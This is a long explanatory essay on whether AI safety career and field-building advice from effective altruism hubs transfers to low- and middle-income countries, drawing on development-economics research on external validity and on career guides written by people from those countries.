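# Does AI safety advice from effective altruism hubs work in low- and middle-income countries?

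## The advice, the cities it came from and the countries it reaches

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Career advice about it usually concerns catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or more, including the loss of human control over AI. Many writers elsewhere use the term more broadly to include discrimination, fraud and other everyday failures. The standard advice uses the narrower meaning, and much of it comes from a few hubs with many AI safety employers, funders and meeting places, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge.

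Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, organised and paid for much of this work early on. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. The movement still accounts for only a small part of global health work but dominates AI safety, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

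A student in Nairobi or São Paulo can read nearly all of the hubs' advice online. The advice transfers if following it there has the same result as it had in Berkeley or London. Whether it transfers could easily vary from one piece of advice to another, or between countries such as Brazil and Kenya.

### How the field grew

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many prominent researchers credit his writings for their choice of career. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that causes disaster by single-mindedly pursuing a trivial goal. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics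 dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

US federal agencies had little interest in funding the research either, so organisations turned to private donors who worried about advanced AI, most of whom had strong ties to effective altruism. The largest is the US funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

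The field used this money to build its own versions of what universities normally provide. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research employ scientists, and fellowships such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, provide training. Many researchers publish first on the web forum LessWrong or as preprints, because even a fast conference takes about three months and they feel they can't wait that long.

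This both helps and hurts people far from the hubs. They can post on LessWrong without a professor's permission, but personal connections matter more where degrees and journals count for less. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than assessing a stranger from the internet.

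### What the hubs advise

The guides by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism, are the nearest thing to a standard text. In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours advises readers to learn to program, study linear algebra, calculus, probability and deep learning, build up "career capital" (roughly, skills, credentials and contacts), and apply to AI companies, academic groups or non-profits. Exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in under a year, but 80,000 Hours warns that others may need several years.

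Two benchmarks in the guide show what following this advice requires. Google DeepMind's safety team suggested that someone who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth interviewing. Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time, unpaid work. 80,000 Hours thinks an applicant to a top-20 PhD programme in machine learning would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. To be third author, a student needs co-authors, which in practice means a supervisor or colleagues who already publish at those conferences.

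The advice to move to a hub is mostly implicit. 80,000 Hours lists geography among the drawbacks of an AI safety career because the jobs are mainly in the Bay Area and London, with some in Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston. It adds that remote work is increasingly possible, but telling people to apply to leading organisations often means telling them to live nearby. To do that, they need a passport that makes a work visa possible, money for the move, and a family that can manage without them.

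People who stay in their home country, or return to it, can do field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* ranks it among the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk, because one hour of it may enable many hours of direct work. It usually takes the form of student groups, reading courses and fellowships. Many of the programmes that serve as models come from rich universities. Harvard has a well-known student team, and MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that a student group can "easily fall apart without strong organisers".

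Even in the hubs, the evidence that field-building works has gaps. 80,000 Hours points to growth from a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, though it grants that public excitement about language models explains some of it. It also cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, more than 60% of whom named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in how they chose their path. The survey is informative about people who entered the field, but it doesn't measure how many attended the same courses and ended up elsewhere, and it would miss people who lacked a visa or an employer.

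80,000 Hours has estimated the effect of BlueDot Impact, an organisation with seven staff that runs AI safety courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those working in the field around 10% more likely to join it, then by this estimate BlueDot has in effect produced nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an illustrative guess. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also a little hard to reconcile with a field of "over a thousand" in 2025, unless BlueDot's alumni make up most of the field, the two counts are based on different definitions of it, or it has grown very fast since.

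Courses are only good value where their graduates can find work. In a city with no AI safety employer, students persuaded by a course will have to emigrate, work remotely or pursue AI safety in their spare time. The hubs' own programmes also train far more people for research than for other work. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but only a few qualified candidates for a job helping to run it. A new programme abroad that copies the research fellowship may therefore add people where competition is already strongest.

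Policy advice starts from where the AI companies are. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* calls the US federal government probably the most consequential AI regulator in the world, because it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. The organisation's *The US AI policy landscape* applies the same reasoning inside Washington, advising readers to decide which AI problems matter most, find the policy levers that affect them, and then look for a job at an institution that holds those levers.

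Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Many think tanks take non-citizens, and some congressional offices take green-card holders, though 80,000 Hours says this makes those jobs even harder to get. A Kenyan reader who followed the advice literally would move to a city where the law bars her from most of the relevant jobs. She could instead apply it to her own government, which may well welcome her, but the advice recommends government work because the US government has power over AI developers, and Kenya's government does not have that power.

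The last strand of advice is about avoiding harm. 80,000 Hours counts podcasts and videos for large audiences as field-building and says they are often someone's first introduction to the subject, so the advice is milder than "avoid mass outreach", as people sometimes shorten it. 80,000 Hours worries about bad outreach. A poor first impression may put off capable people, who tend to have other options, and clumsy advocates may alienate allies. Advocates in government may tie AI safety to one political camp. On technical careers, 80,000 Hours warns that people will face hard judgements about whether their work is beneficial, and directs them to separate advice on jobs that advance AI capabilities, which means making the systems more powerful.

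These cautions fit a particular setting. 80,000 Hours reasons that people who make the case for AI safety won't be "starting from scratch", because many listeners are already worried. Staying quiet has different consequences where few have heard of the problem. One political danger it mentions is an association with liberal politics, in the American sense. Avoiding capabilities work is also easier for someone with another job offer. 80,000 Hours suggests that the best way for many people to test their fit is to take an ordinary machine learning job, but in a country without safety employers, they may spend their whole careers in such jobs.

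The table lists the five pieces of advice and their conditions. 80,000 Hours states the citizenship requirement explicitly, but most of the other conditions are inferences from how the advice is supposed to work.

| Advice | What it recommends | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and applications | Learn programming, mathematics and machine learning, perhaps take a PhD, and apply to leading organisations | Months or years with little or no pay; professors who can supervise; employers who will consider the applicant |
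| Relocation | Live near the employers, mainly in the Bay Area or London | A passport that can lead to a work visa; savings; few duties at home |
| Field-building | Start student groups, reading courses and fellowships | Organisers with free time; mentors; a funder; jobs for the people who finish |
| Host governments | Seek influence on governments with power over AI developers | Citizenship of such a country, or a home government with leverage of its own |
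| Caution | Avoid careless outreach, partisan labels and work that speeds up AI capabilities | Listeners who already know the issue; a choice of jobs; politics that resemble American politics |

### Which countries count as low- and middle-income

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. Each July the Bank sorts economies by the previous calendar year's gross national income per person, which is the total income a country's residents earn at home and abroad divided by the population. From July 2026 to June 2027, a country is low-income at $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income from $1,176 to $4,635, upper-middle-income from $4,636 to $14,375, and high-income above that (Our World in Data, *World Bank income groups*, 2026).

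The World Bank classifies China, Brazil and Argentina as upper-middle-income countries, and India and Kenya as lower-middle-income. All five were in the same groups on the previous year's list, and none was among the six countries that changed groups in the Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

China still counts as middle-income, but its income per person in 2025 was $14,230, only $145 below the World Bank's high-income line, as Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* reported from an Our World in Data analysis. Argentina's figure, $14,650, is above the line, but the Bank keeps the country in the upper-middle-income group because its method works poorly when high inflation persists. Income per person is $10,550 in Brazil, $2,760 in India and $2,200 in Kenya.

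China and Kenya are both labelled "LMICs", but the average income in China is about six and a half times the average in Kenya. The average in the United States, $88,810, is about six times China's. By this measure, a Kenyan organiser who borrows a method from Beijing faces a slightly wider income gap than a Chinese organiser who borrows one from San Francisco.

A country's income group also depends partly on accidents of measurement. Jordan moved up in 2026 after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo moved up mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, as the World Bank explains. Neither revision would help a student there find a supervisor. The measure also doesn't adjust for local prices, as Our World in Data discusses in *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*. This matters for grants because the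 same number of dollars pays for more months of living costs in a cheap city than in London.

Income per person is a weak guide to the conditions the advice depends on. A poor country can have a few excellent engineering colleges. China spends a larger share of its economy on research than many European countries do and is among the world leaders in AI, as Human Progress notes. The case for influencing a government with AI developers under its jurisdiction therefore applies to China, although tips on congressional staffing won't help there. Kenya's government has little leverage over AI developers, and better tactics for influencing that government won't give it more.

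### What kinds of evidence exist

The most direct way to test whether the advice transfers would be a controlled trial. Organisers would give hub advice to one group of students and locally written advice to a comparable group, then count how many in each had found useful work some years later. 80,000 Hours bases its case for field-building on growth figures, a survey, examples and its own estimates rather than on such a trial.

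The evidence from LMICs is more scattered. It includes general theory about when a method that worked in one place should work in another, and arguments from people who know the countries, including a career guide by authors from LMICs. Organisers in Latin America, India and Africa have described their programmes, and Renan Araujo has written an essay drawing on the Latin American experience. One hackathon format ran in seventeen cities, which allows a rough comparison. Grant records show who pays, and surveys cover universities, migration and public attitudes. Researchers have also run experiments on AI models, though not on careers, to see whether safety training works across languages. Public records show which laws and government institutes countries have adopted, but a law's existence is weak evidence that any particular piece of advice led to it.

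## When a method that worked in one country should work in another

Social scientists call the extent to which a finding from one setting holds in another its "external validity". Much of the research on it comes from development economics, because aid agencies often fund a programme in one country after it has done well elsewhere. Computer scientists describe a similar problem with AI, the "portability trap", in which people assume that a system will work outside the social setting its designers had in mind.

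The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, describes a nutrition project that failed when it was copied in another country. The original project, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, combined feeding, health measures and lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. The Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition as common inside the project's areas as outside them, even though caregivers inside knew more about looking after children.

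The usual account is that the project failed for two reasons. Many families gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, and someone else in the household ate the child's share. The project also aimed its teaching at mothers, who often didn't decide what their children ate. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and when a wife lives with her husband's family, her mother-in-law runs the women's side of the household.

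### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright separates three claims that people often run together: that a method works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A randomised controlled trial, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the method and then compare the groups, is good at establishing that it worked somewhere. Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, sets out what she considers the weakest valid argument from such a result to a prediction about a new place. It has three premises:

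1. The method can play a causal role in producing the outcome there.
2. If it can play that role there, it can play it here.
3. The support factors it needs are present for at least some people here.

A support factor is a local condition that a method needs in order to work. Mexico's Progresa programme, for example, paid mothers on condition that they got prenatal care and sent their children to school. About thirty countries now have similar schemes. Santiago Levy, who created Progresa, has said that such schemes will obviously fail in many of the places that want them, in some cases because there are no clinics to attend.

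If all three of Cartwright's premises hold, the method will help some people here, but it might help only a few, or only a little. A trial supports only the first premise. To defend the second, people need a theory of why the method works, and for the third they also need a good deal of local knowledge. Even the first premise is uncertain for field-building, because 80,000 Hours's case for it isn't based on a trial.

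Cartwright also puts the point as an equation:

`Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)`

Here `u` is a person, `Y(u)` is that person's outcome, and `X(u)` is how much of the method the person receives. `a(u)` is a baseline, and `W(u)` is the combined contribution of other causes that act separately. `b(u)` is how much the method does for that person, which depends on the person's support factors. An ideal trial that gives the treated group `X = 1` and the comparison group `X = 0` measures the average of `b` across its participants. This average can be positive even if the method does nothing for many participants and harms a few. It will usually be different in a population with a different mix of support factors, even if the same equation holds there.

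The Bangladesh project supplied food, one obvious support factor, but Cartwright says it failed because handing out food often didn't lead to extra feeding there, as it had in Tamil Nadu. She suggests that the two places may still share a more general principle: better knowledge improves a child's nutrition when the person who has it gives the child extra food, controls the shopping and the serving, and puts the child's interests first. Mothers in Tamil Nadu met these conditions well enough, but many in Bangladesh did not.

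A method also needs an unbroken chain of causes between the first step and the result. Cartwright gives the example of British social workers who press fathers to attend parenting classes. This may leave some fathers better informed, but others may feel publicly humiliated and become violent, perhaps towards the child.

Cartwright agrees that running more trials in more places helps, but thinks it supports the second premise only if there is reason to expect the pattern to continue. Physicists can measure the charge of one electron and generalise to all electrons because they have good grounds for thinking electrons are alike, but researchers rarely have such grounds for social programmes. A trial in the new place would be better evidence, though its participants may not be typical and conditions may change before anyone acts on the result.

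Hardly anyone choosing a career or starting a student group could fully meet her standard. She accepts that people have to take some claims on trust, but writing out the premises at least shows them which ones.

### Adjusting for a different population

Sometimes a known difference between two places has a simple remedy. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers tend to list threats to generalisation and seldom state the assumptions that would permit it. The two computer scientists set out to supply those assumptions mathematically. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and ask what the treatment would do in New York, where people in their example are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

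`P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

The symbols mean the following:

- `x` is the treatment and `y` is the outcome. `do(x)` means that someone gives people the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing those who chose it for themselves.
- `z` is a group, such as an age group, and `Σ_z` means adding up over all the groups.
- `P(y | do(x), z)` is the probability of the outcome for people in group `z` who get the treatment. It comes from the original trial.
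- `P*(z)` is the share of people in the new population who belong to group `z`. The asterisk marks the new population.
- `P*(y | do(x))` is the prediction, the probability of the outcome in the new population if everyone there gets the treatment.

We can estimate the method's result in the new country by averaging each group's result from the first country, weighted by that group's share of the new country's population.

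Suppose, as an invented example, that a fellowship leads to AI safety jobs for 40% of participants who can legally work in a hub and 10% of those who can't. In a country where 80% of participants can work in a hub, the overall placement rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. In a country where only 10% can, it is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%. The fellowship is equally effective for each group in both countries, but an organiser who expected 34% in the second would overestimate the placement rate by 21 percentage points.

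These placement rates include fellows who would have found such jobs anyway. To estimate the fellowship's effect, the organiser would need to do the same calculation for similar people who didn't attend and compare the results. If half as many in each group would have found jobs without the fellowship, it adds 17 percentage points in the first place and 6.5 in the second.

The calculation is correct only if the placement rates stay at 40% for fellows with hub work rights and 10% for fellows without them. Suppose local employers in the original city hired most of the successful fellows without hub work rights, but the second country has no such employers. Placement among these fellows falls to 2%. Recruiters in the hubs also don't know the new organisers, so placement among fellows with hub work rights falls to 25%. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.3%, about a third of the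 13% estimated by reweighting.

Reweighting can only correct for differences found in the original data. If every fellow in the first city had employers nearby, no choice of weights will show how fellows without them would do. This may be a common problem with advice from hubs, because people there could easily overlook a support factor that everyone around them has.

Reweighting by the wrong characteristic can also mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that researchers record language skill instead of age. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but language skill is only correlated with age. If New Yorkers are as old as people in Los Angeles but learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. The data on skill can be exactly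 the same in both cases, so researchers need to know why the populations differ before they can choose a formula.

The right to work in a hub might be a stand-in of this kind. Perhaps the fellows who had that right did better mainly because they had attended well-known universities. In that case, a country whose students all had the right to work in a hub could still have a placement rate far below 40%.

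### The same reform under two organisations

Two places can also differ in who runs the method. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested this within one country. The reform gave schools money to hire an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract, at much lower pay than a civil servant. In theory such teachers work harder, because a school can decline to renew a poor teacher's contract. An earlier trial in western Kenya, in which an NGO ran the program, had found large gains for pupils.

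The researchers selected 192 government primary schools from all eight Kenyan provinces. They randomly assigned 64 schools to get no extra teacher, 64 to get one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 to get one through World Vision Kenya, part of an international NGO. Both organisations used the same contracts, which ran from June 2010 to October 2011. Pupils then sat tests in English and mathematics.

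In the NGO's schools, scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) compared with schools that got no teacher. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools the gain was about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Those figures adjust for the schools' scores before the reform, which matters because the ministry's schools happened to start somewhat ahead. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 for the NGO and 0.12 for the ministry, a gap of only 0.03. Bold and colleagues checked the lottery and the test data, found no sign of tampering, and argue that the adjustment is right. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it is larger and clearer in an analysis that compares each school with itself over time. The result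 is good evidence, but it is less clear-cut than "worked for the NGO, failed for the government" suggests.

Differences between the teachers explain little of the gap. Bold and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that politics and administration contributed to it. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and the government largely met this demand in September 2011. Teachers under the ministry may therefore have stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their pay, and their schools received fewer monitoring visits.

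The trial also varied pay, who did the hiring, and whether parents and others on the school's management committee got training in overseeing the teacher. For both organisations, the best combination included high pay and a trained committee. The NGO did best when schools hired their own teachers, with a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations, while the ministry did best when officials hired centrally, with a gain of about 0.5. Each of these combinations covered only four schools, so the exact sizes of the gains are unreliable, but the results suggest that the government could have made the reform work with a design suited to its bureaucracy. It left the committee training out of the national programme.

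Since both organisations worked in Kenya, the trial can't show what happens when a method is used in another country. But whether the method worked seems to have depended on which organisation used it, so "does this work in Kenya?" looks like a poor question.

### How well one evaluation predicts another

The economist Eva Vivalt studied the same problem by collecting evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers and deworming. Her World Economic Forum article (2014) explains that two people coded each paper and a third settled their disagreements. She compared results from different evaluations of the same programme and outcome, such as the effect of school meals on test scores.

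According to Collins's *Generalisability*, the collection held 635 papers and 15,024 estimates by the time of Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020). Someone who used one study to predict whether a similar study elsewhere would find a positive or a negative effect was typically right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

*How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes a different measure from an early draft. After one positive and statistically significant result, the next had about a 32% chance of also being positive and significant, a 61% chance of being insignificant, and a 7% chance of being significantly negative.

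Not all of this variation comes from real differences between places. A small study of a programme that works equally well everywhere can still miss the effect, or even find the opposite one, because of who happened to take part. Vivalt's 2019 slides list such sampling error as one possible explanation, along with differences in context and implementation and a bias towards publishing striking results. The figures therefore measure how badly a single study predicts the next one, not how often programmes fail when they move to a new place.

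Some of the variation is predictable. Vivalt found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or NGOs, even after she allowed for sample size, which fits the Kenyan result. Accounting for such features appreciably reduced the unexplained variation, so someone who knows how two programmes differ can predict results better than the raw figures suggest. None of her 20 types of programme was career advice, so the 61% does not directly apply to it. Still, anyone who hopes to repeat a single success from Oxford or Berkeley should probably expect a weaker result.

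### Mechanisms may travel where results do not

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, of the research centre J-PAL at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are more optimistic. In *The Generalizability Puzzle*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, they argue that people should ask whether the mechanism behind a result (the reason people responded as they did) will work in the new place. They reject both the view that a study in Kenya can't inform policy in Rwanda and the view that every country must run its own trial before adopting a programme.

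Their main example comes from rural India, where Glennerster helped to evaluate vaccination camps. Some camps gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when the child had finished the course. Around those camps 39% of children were fully immunised, against 6% in comparison villages with neither camps nor gifts. Lentils may not appeal to parents elsewhere, but people in many countries put off things that protect their future health, and Bates and Glennerster expect this behaviour to be much more widely shared than a liking for lentils. More than half a dozen trials in five countries have found that a small price cut can greatly raise demand for preventive health products.

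They suggest checking four things in order:

1. What is the theory behind the programme, broken down into steps?
2. Do the local conditions hold for that theory to apply?
3. How strong is the evidence for the general change in behaviour that the programme needs?
4. What evidence is there that someone can carry the programme out well locally?

In theory, vaccination gifts should work where parents can get vaccines and don't strongly object to them, but fail to keep going back. The Indian study fits this, since 78% of children there got at least one vaccine even without gifts. In Sierra Leone, Karachi in Pakistan and the Indian state of Haryana, many children also start the course and fewer finish it. The evidence on how parents would respond to gifts comes from wider research on prices and incentives. The choice of gift depends most on local conditions. Electronic payments could replace lentils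 in Karachi and Haryana, but few people in poor rural parts of Sierra Leone use mobile money, so agencies there considered fortified food.

The framework can also lead to a decision not to copy a programme. In Kenya, teenagers learned from a short video and some statistics that older men were more likely to have HIV, and the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60%. Rwanda's government wanted to know if the lesson would work there. In theory, it works only if girls don't already know about the risk, so a team from J-PAL's Africa office and the Rwanda Biomedical Center checked this with a two-week survey. Most girls knew that older men were more likely to be infected, but they overestimated how many men had HIV. Among students, 42% thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties did, when the true figure for men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%. Accurate statistics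 might have made unprotected sex seem safer to them, so J-PAL advised against the programme.

Lessons from poor countries can also apply in rich ones. In Kenya, new textbooks helped only the best pupils, because most of the others were too far behind to use them. In India, volunteers helped children who had fallen behind by teaching them at their current level. Researchers in Chicago drew on both findings, along with work in Texas, when they chose to test tutoring for boys who were years behind in mathematics. The boys' scores rose a lot.

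Bates and Glennerster are more optimistic than Cartwright, but all three want both a theory of why a method works and local facts, and none of them thinks that counting successful trials is enough. A weakness of the mechanisms approach is that a trial tests a whole programme, so people have to infer the mechanism afterwards. Bates and Glennerster admit that they don't have much evidence on exactly why the Kenyan HIV lesson worked so well.

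They also say that if handing out food proved too difficult in Sierra Leone, this would show only that implementation had failed, not that the Indian finding didn't generalise. That seems right about how parents respond to incentives, but someone deciding whether to start the programme also has to consider that the children would still miss their vaccines. The case of the Kenyan teachers suggests that the fourth step deserves at least as much attention as the other three.

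### Copying the form without the function

Governments sometimes copy the structure of an organisation that works well elsewhere, but the new organisation doesn't do the job. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls this isomorphic mimicry. The copied structure hides the failure, which is part of the paper's explanation for how donors and governments can spend so long on "development" while building so little ability to carry out basic tasks.

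The idea of mimicry comes from biology, where a harmless species may gain protection by looking like a dangerous one. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell applied it to organisations that copy one another. Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012) points out that mimicry helps the animal, whereas development writers use the word for something harmful. Andrews has applied the idea to public finance reforms in Africa.

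Donors can make the problem worse without meaning to. Pritchett and colleagues, quoted in Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, argue that development agencies find it more attractive to measure their spending or the reforms a government adopts than to create conditions in which new approaches can emerge and be shown to work. A government that wants funding then has a reason to pass a law or draw up an organisation chart, even if nothing else changes. When countries copy European Union law on AI, the same question arises of whether anything besides the law changes.

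A new institution may achieve little because it is young or short of money, rather than because of mimicry. Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which outsiders expect far too much of a new system too early and so undercut local learning and political support. Resemblance to a foreign model does little to distinguish these cases, so an observer has to look at what the institution does over time.

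### Questions for any piece of advice

Someone deciding whether to follow a piece of advice in a new country could ask:

1. **What did it achieve where it began, and compared with what?** Successful people who followed the advice might have succeeded without it.
2. **Why did it work there?** The answer should be a chain of steps, so that a person can look for the one most likely to break.
3. **What did it need that everyone there already had?** People in the original place may be the least likely to notice, so it helps to ask someone who has tried the advice elsewhere.
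4. **Do the same actions amount to the same thing here?** A lesson for mothers reached the person in charge of a child's food in Tamil Nadu, but often not in Bangladesh.
5. **Do similar people get similar results in both places, or does the new setting change the odds for everyone?** If only the mix of people differs, reweighting gives a reasonable forecast.
6. **Who will carry it out, and who might oppose it?** The best version for an NGO may be the wrong one for a ministry.
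7. **What would show that it is working, apart from its looking like the original?**
8. **Which of these can someone find out cheaply before starting?** In Rwanda it took two weeks.

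## Arguments about careers and priorities from lower- and middle-income countries

People in LMICs who are interested in AI safety soon face two disputed questions. One is where to work and on whose problems. The other is whether catastrophic risk deserves so much attention in countries where AI already does smaller but more certain harm. Most of the writing on both questions consists of essays, guides and replies, which can show what premises a conclusion depends on but rarely whether those premises are true.

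### Global problems or local ones

In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026), a Latin American reader, asked whether people from the region would have to "migrate to the US to make a big impact".

A group of effective altruists from India, Malaysia and Colombia had already tackled a broader version of this in a career guide for people in LMICs. They wrote about effective altruism as a whole, so their advice covers AI safety only as one global problem among several. They think newcomers should build career capital first, and then work on global problems unless they have a clear reason to choose a local one. Their case for global problems has roughly four premises:

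1. The very best ways of doing good may be 10 to 100 times better than the average, so it pays to choose carefully.
2. The world's most important problem is unlikely to lie only in one's own country.
3. The organisations that work on global problems are mostly in rich countries, but they increasingly hire remotely or help with immigration.
4. People from LMICs bring knowledge that these organisations lack, since white men from rich countries dominate them.

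The second premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine where a particular person should work. A Colombian official who prepares her country for pandemics is working on a global problem without leaving Bogotá. The group accepts this and suggests choosing the global problem first, then asking what one's own country can contribute. People often miss this middle option and treat an argument for working on global problems as an argument for moving to a hub.

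The third premise is the weakest, because elsewhere in the guide the group accepts that visas, money and family ties keep many people out of these jobs. Both statements can be true, but then whether the default advice suits someone depends heavily on their odds of getting such a job.

Whether someone should try for a job in a hub depends a great deal on whether she can come back to useful work at home if she fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that the hub job would do ten times as much good as the best job at home. If trying means giving up the home job permanently, and failure leaves her with nothing useful to do, she should try only if her chance of success is above 10%. If she loses only two years of a forty-year career by failing, a chance of about 0.6% is enough.

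The "ten times" also has to refer to what she adds beyond the next applicant. If the runner-up would have done the hub job nine-tenths as well, and nobody else would have taken the job at home, she would add about as much in either job.

The group allows several exceptions to its default. Someone from India, China or Brazil can reach hundreds of millions of people by working on a local problem. Policy work can be especially valuable, and civil servants in some LMICs have unusual influence. Strong local knowledge or contacts can also be the deciding factor. These exceptions cover many people, since India, China and Brazil alone are home to nearly half the LMIC population. For AI safety, though, a government with power over AI developers is a more convincing reason to stay than a large population.

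The advice to build skills first is less controversial, but it costs money. The group recommends improving professional English, attending conferences, finding mentors and doing small volunteer projects, but concedes that many people can't afford to concentrate on this. They could take a salaried job in a related field and learn on the side, and the group wants funders to do more to help.

They are also wary of groups that begin by researching their own country's priorities, because people easily find reasons to support causes they already liked. One test they pass on is whether a group can spare at least 100 hours over six months or more. Effective altruists in the Philippines found a method that needed less work. They took lists of charities that evaluators abroad rated highly, checked which ones operated in the Philippines, and adapted the existing calculations. By their estimate, one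 vitamin A programme there was about 3.8 times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

In 2026 a reader who had looked at the options for early-career people in Chile favoured going abroad. The reader wrote that people there strongly prefer local work, but usually without a good argument that it achieves more, and that the strongest opportunities were mostly in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union, "for better or worse". This is one person's judgement, unsupported by figures. Even if the reader is right about where the best jobs are, going abroad could be poor advice for most Chileans if very few of them can get those jobs.

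### How much of the community playbook to copy

On community building, the group from India, Malaysia and Colombia strongly recommends building on what has worked elsewhere, because much of it "transfer[s] well across regions". The group also warns that the global playbook may not entirely fit new cultures, but doesn't specify which parts transfer.

They list choices that organisers should make afresh, including whether another name would work better than "effective altruism" and whether groups should form around universities, cities or the whole country. Organisers might also drop the movement's jargon and some of its social habits. Like the hubs, they see advantages in recruiting students, but they fear that a community of students alone will think too much alike. They also point out that a reading group is easier to start than a research project, so people who are bad at organising may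 start one.

One reader of the guide noticed that thriving communities outside the hubs often had a few compatriots who first went into direct work and then helped people at home. If so, emigration isn't simply a loss to the country. But the reader considered only communities that had thrived, and emigrants from some other countries may never have helped anyone back home.

Translation is an older test of the same question. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who had lived in China for almost a year, argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that most translation should wait, and should wait longest where language, culture and politics differ most. He gave four reasons:

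- First impressions last. Many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning money to give away, despite its repeated denials.
- Good translation is hard. An early Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice, and it sounded both foreign and like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.
- The English texts were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction, concentrated on charity and global health, while Todd and his colleagues had come to think catastrophic risks more urgent.
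- Mass outreach oversimplifies. Someone who puts in ten times the effort of a casual supporter, and works ten times as effectively, does 100 times as much good, so a few committed people are worth more than a large audience.

Todd proposed starting with conversations among a few people who knew both the ideas and the country. Once there were about 100 of them, they could draft materials, test these on people they knew, and publish much later. He preferred new writing to translation. A Chinese advocate might begin with Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BC who taught universal concern for all people, and leave out the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

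One reader objected that most of this argues against mass publicity, not translation. The reader said that leaders of small groups wanted a few texts in their own language to discuss, and that without them a group might drift further from the original ideas than it would with a mediocre translation. Todd answered that in practice people tend to translate a book and release it widely.

Someone familiar with the movement's early years in Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd. German readers could get *Doing Good Better* and a book by Singer, but much of the advanced material existed only in English. The movement then struggled to correct the impression that it was about donating to charity and putting Singer's views into practice. This is decent evidence that first impressions last, but weaker evidence for waiting, because a fuller set of translations might have prevented the same mistake.

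Todd also answered the worry that nobody will join a movement they can't read about. In a survey of the community, personal referral was the most common way people got involved. But many respondents presumably lived in places where books and websites about the movement already existed, so their friends had material to share with them.

By August 2022 Coefficient Giving was looking for bilingual people to translate web pages on AI safety and related subjects. Anyone can now get a machine translation of an English page, so delaying a translation no longer keeps clumsy versions out of circulation, though it can still prevent a clumsy publicity campaign. Todd guessed that translating into French was relatively safe and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic needed the longest wait. Spanish and Portuguese are presumably closer to French in this respect, so his argument for delay is weaker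 for most of Latin America than for China.

### Whether catastrophic risk is the right agenda

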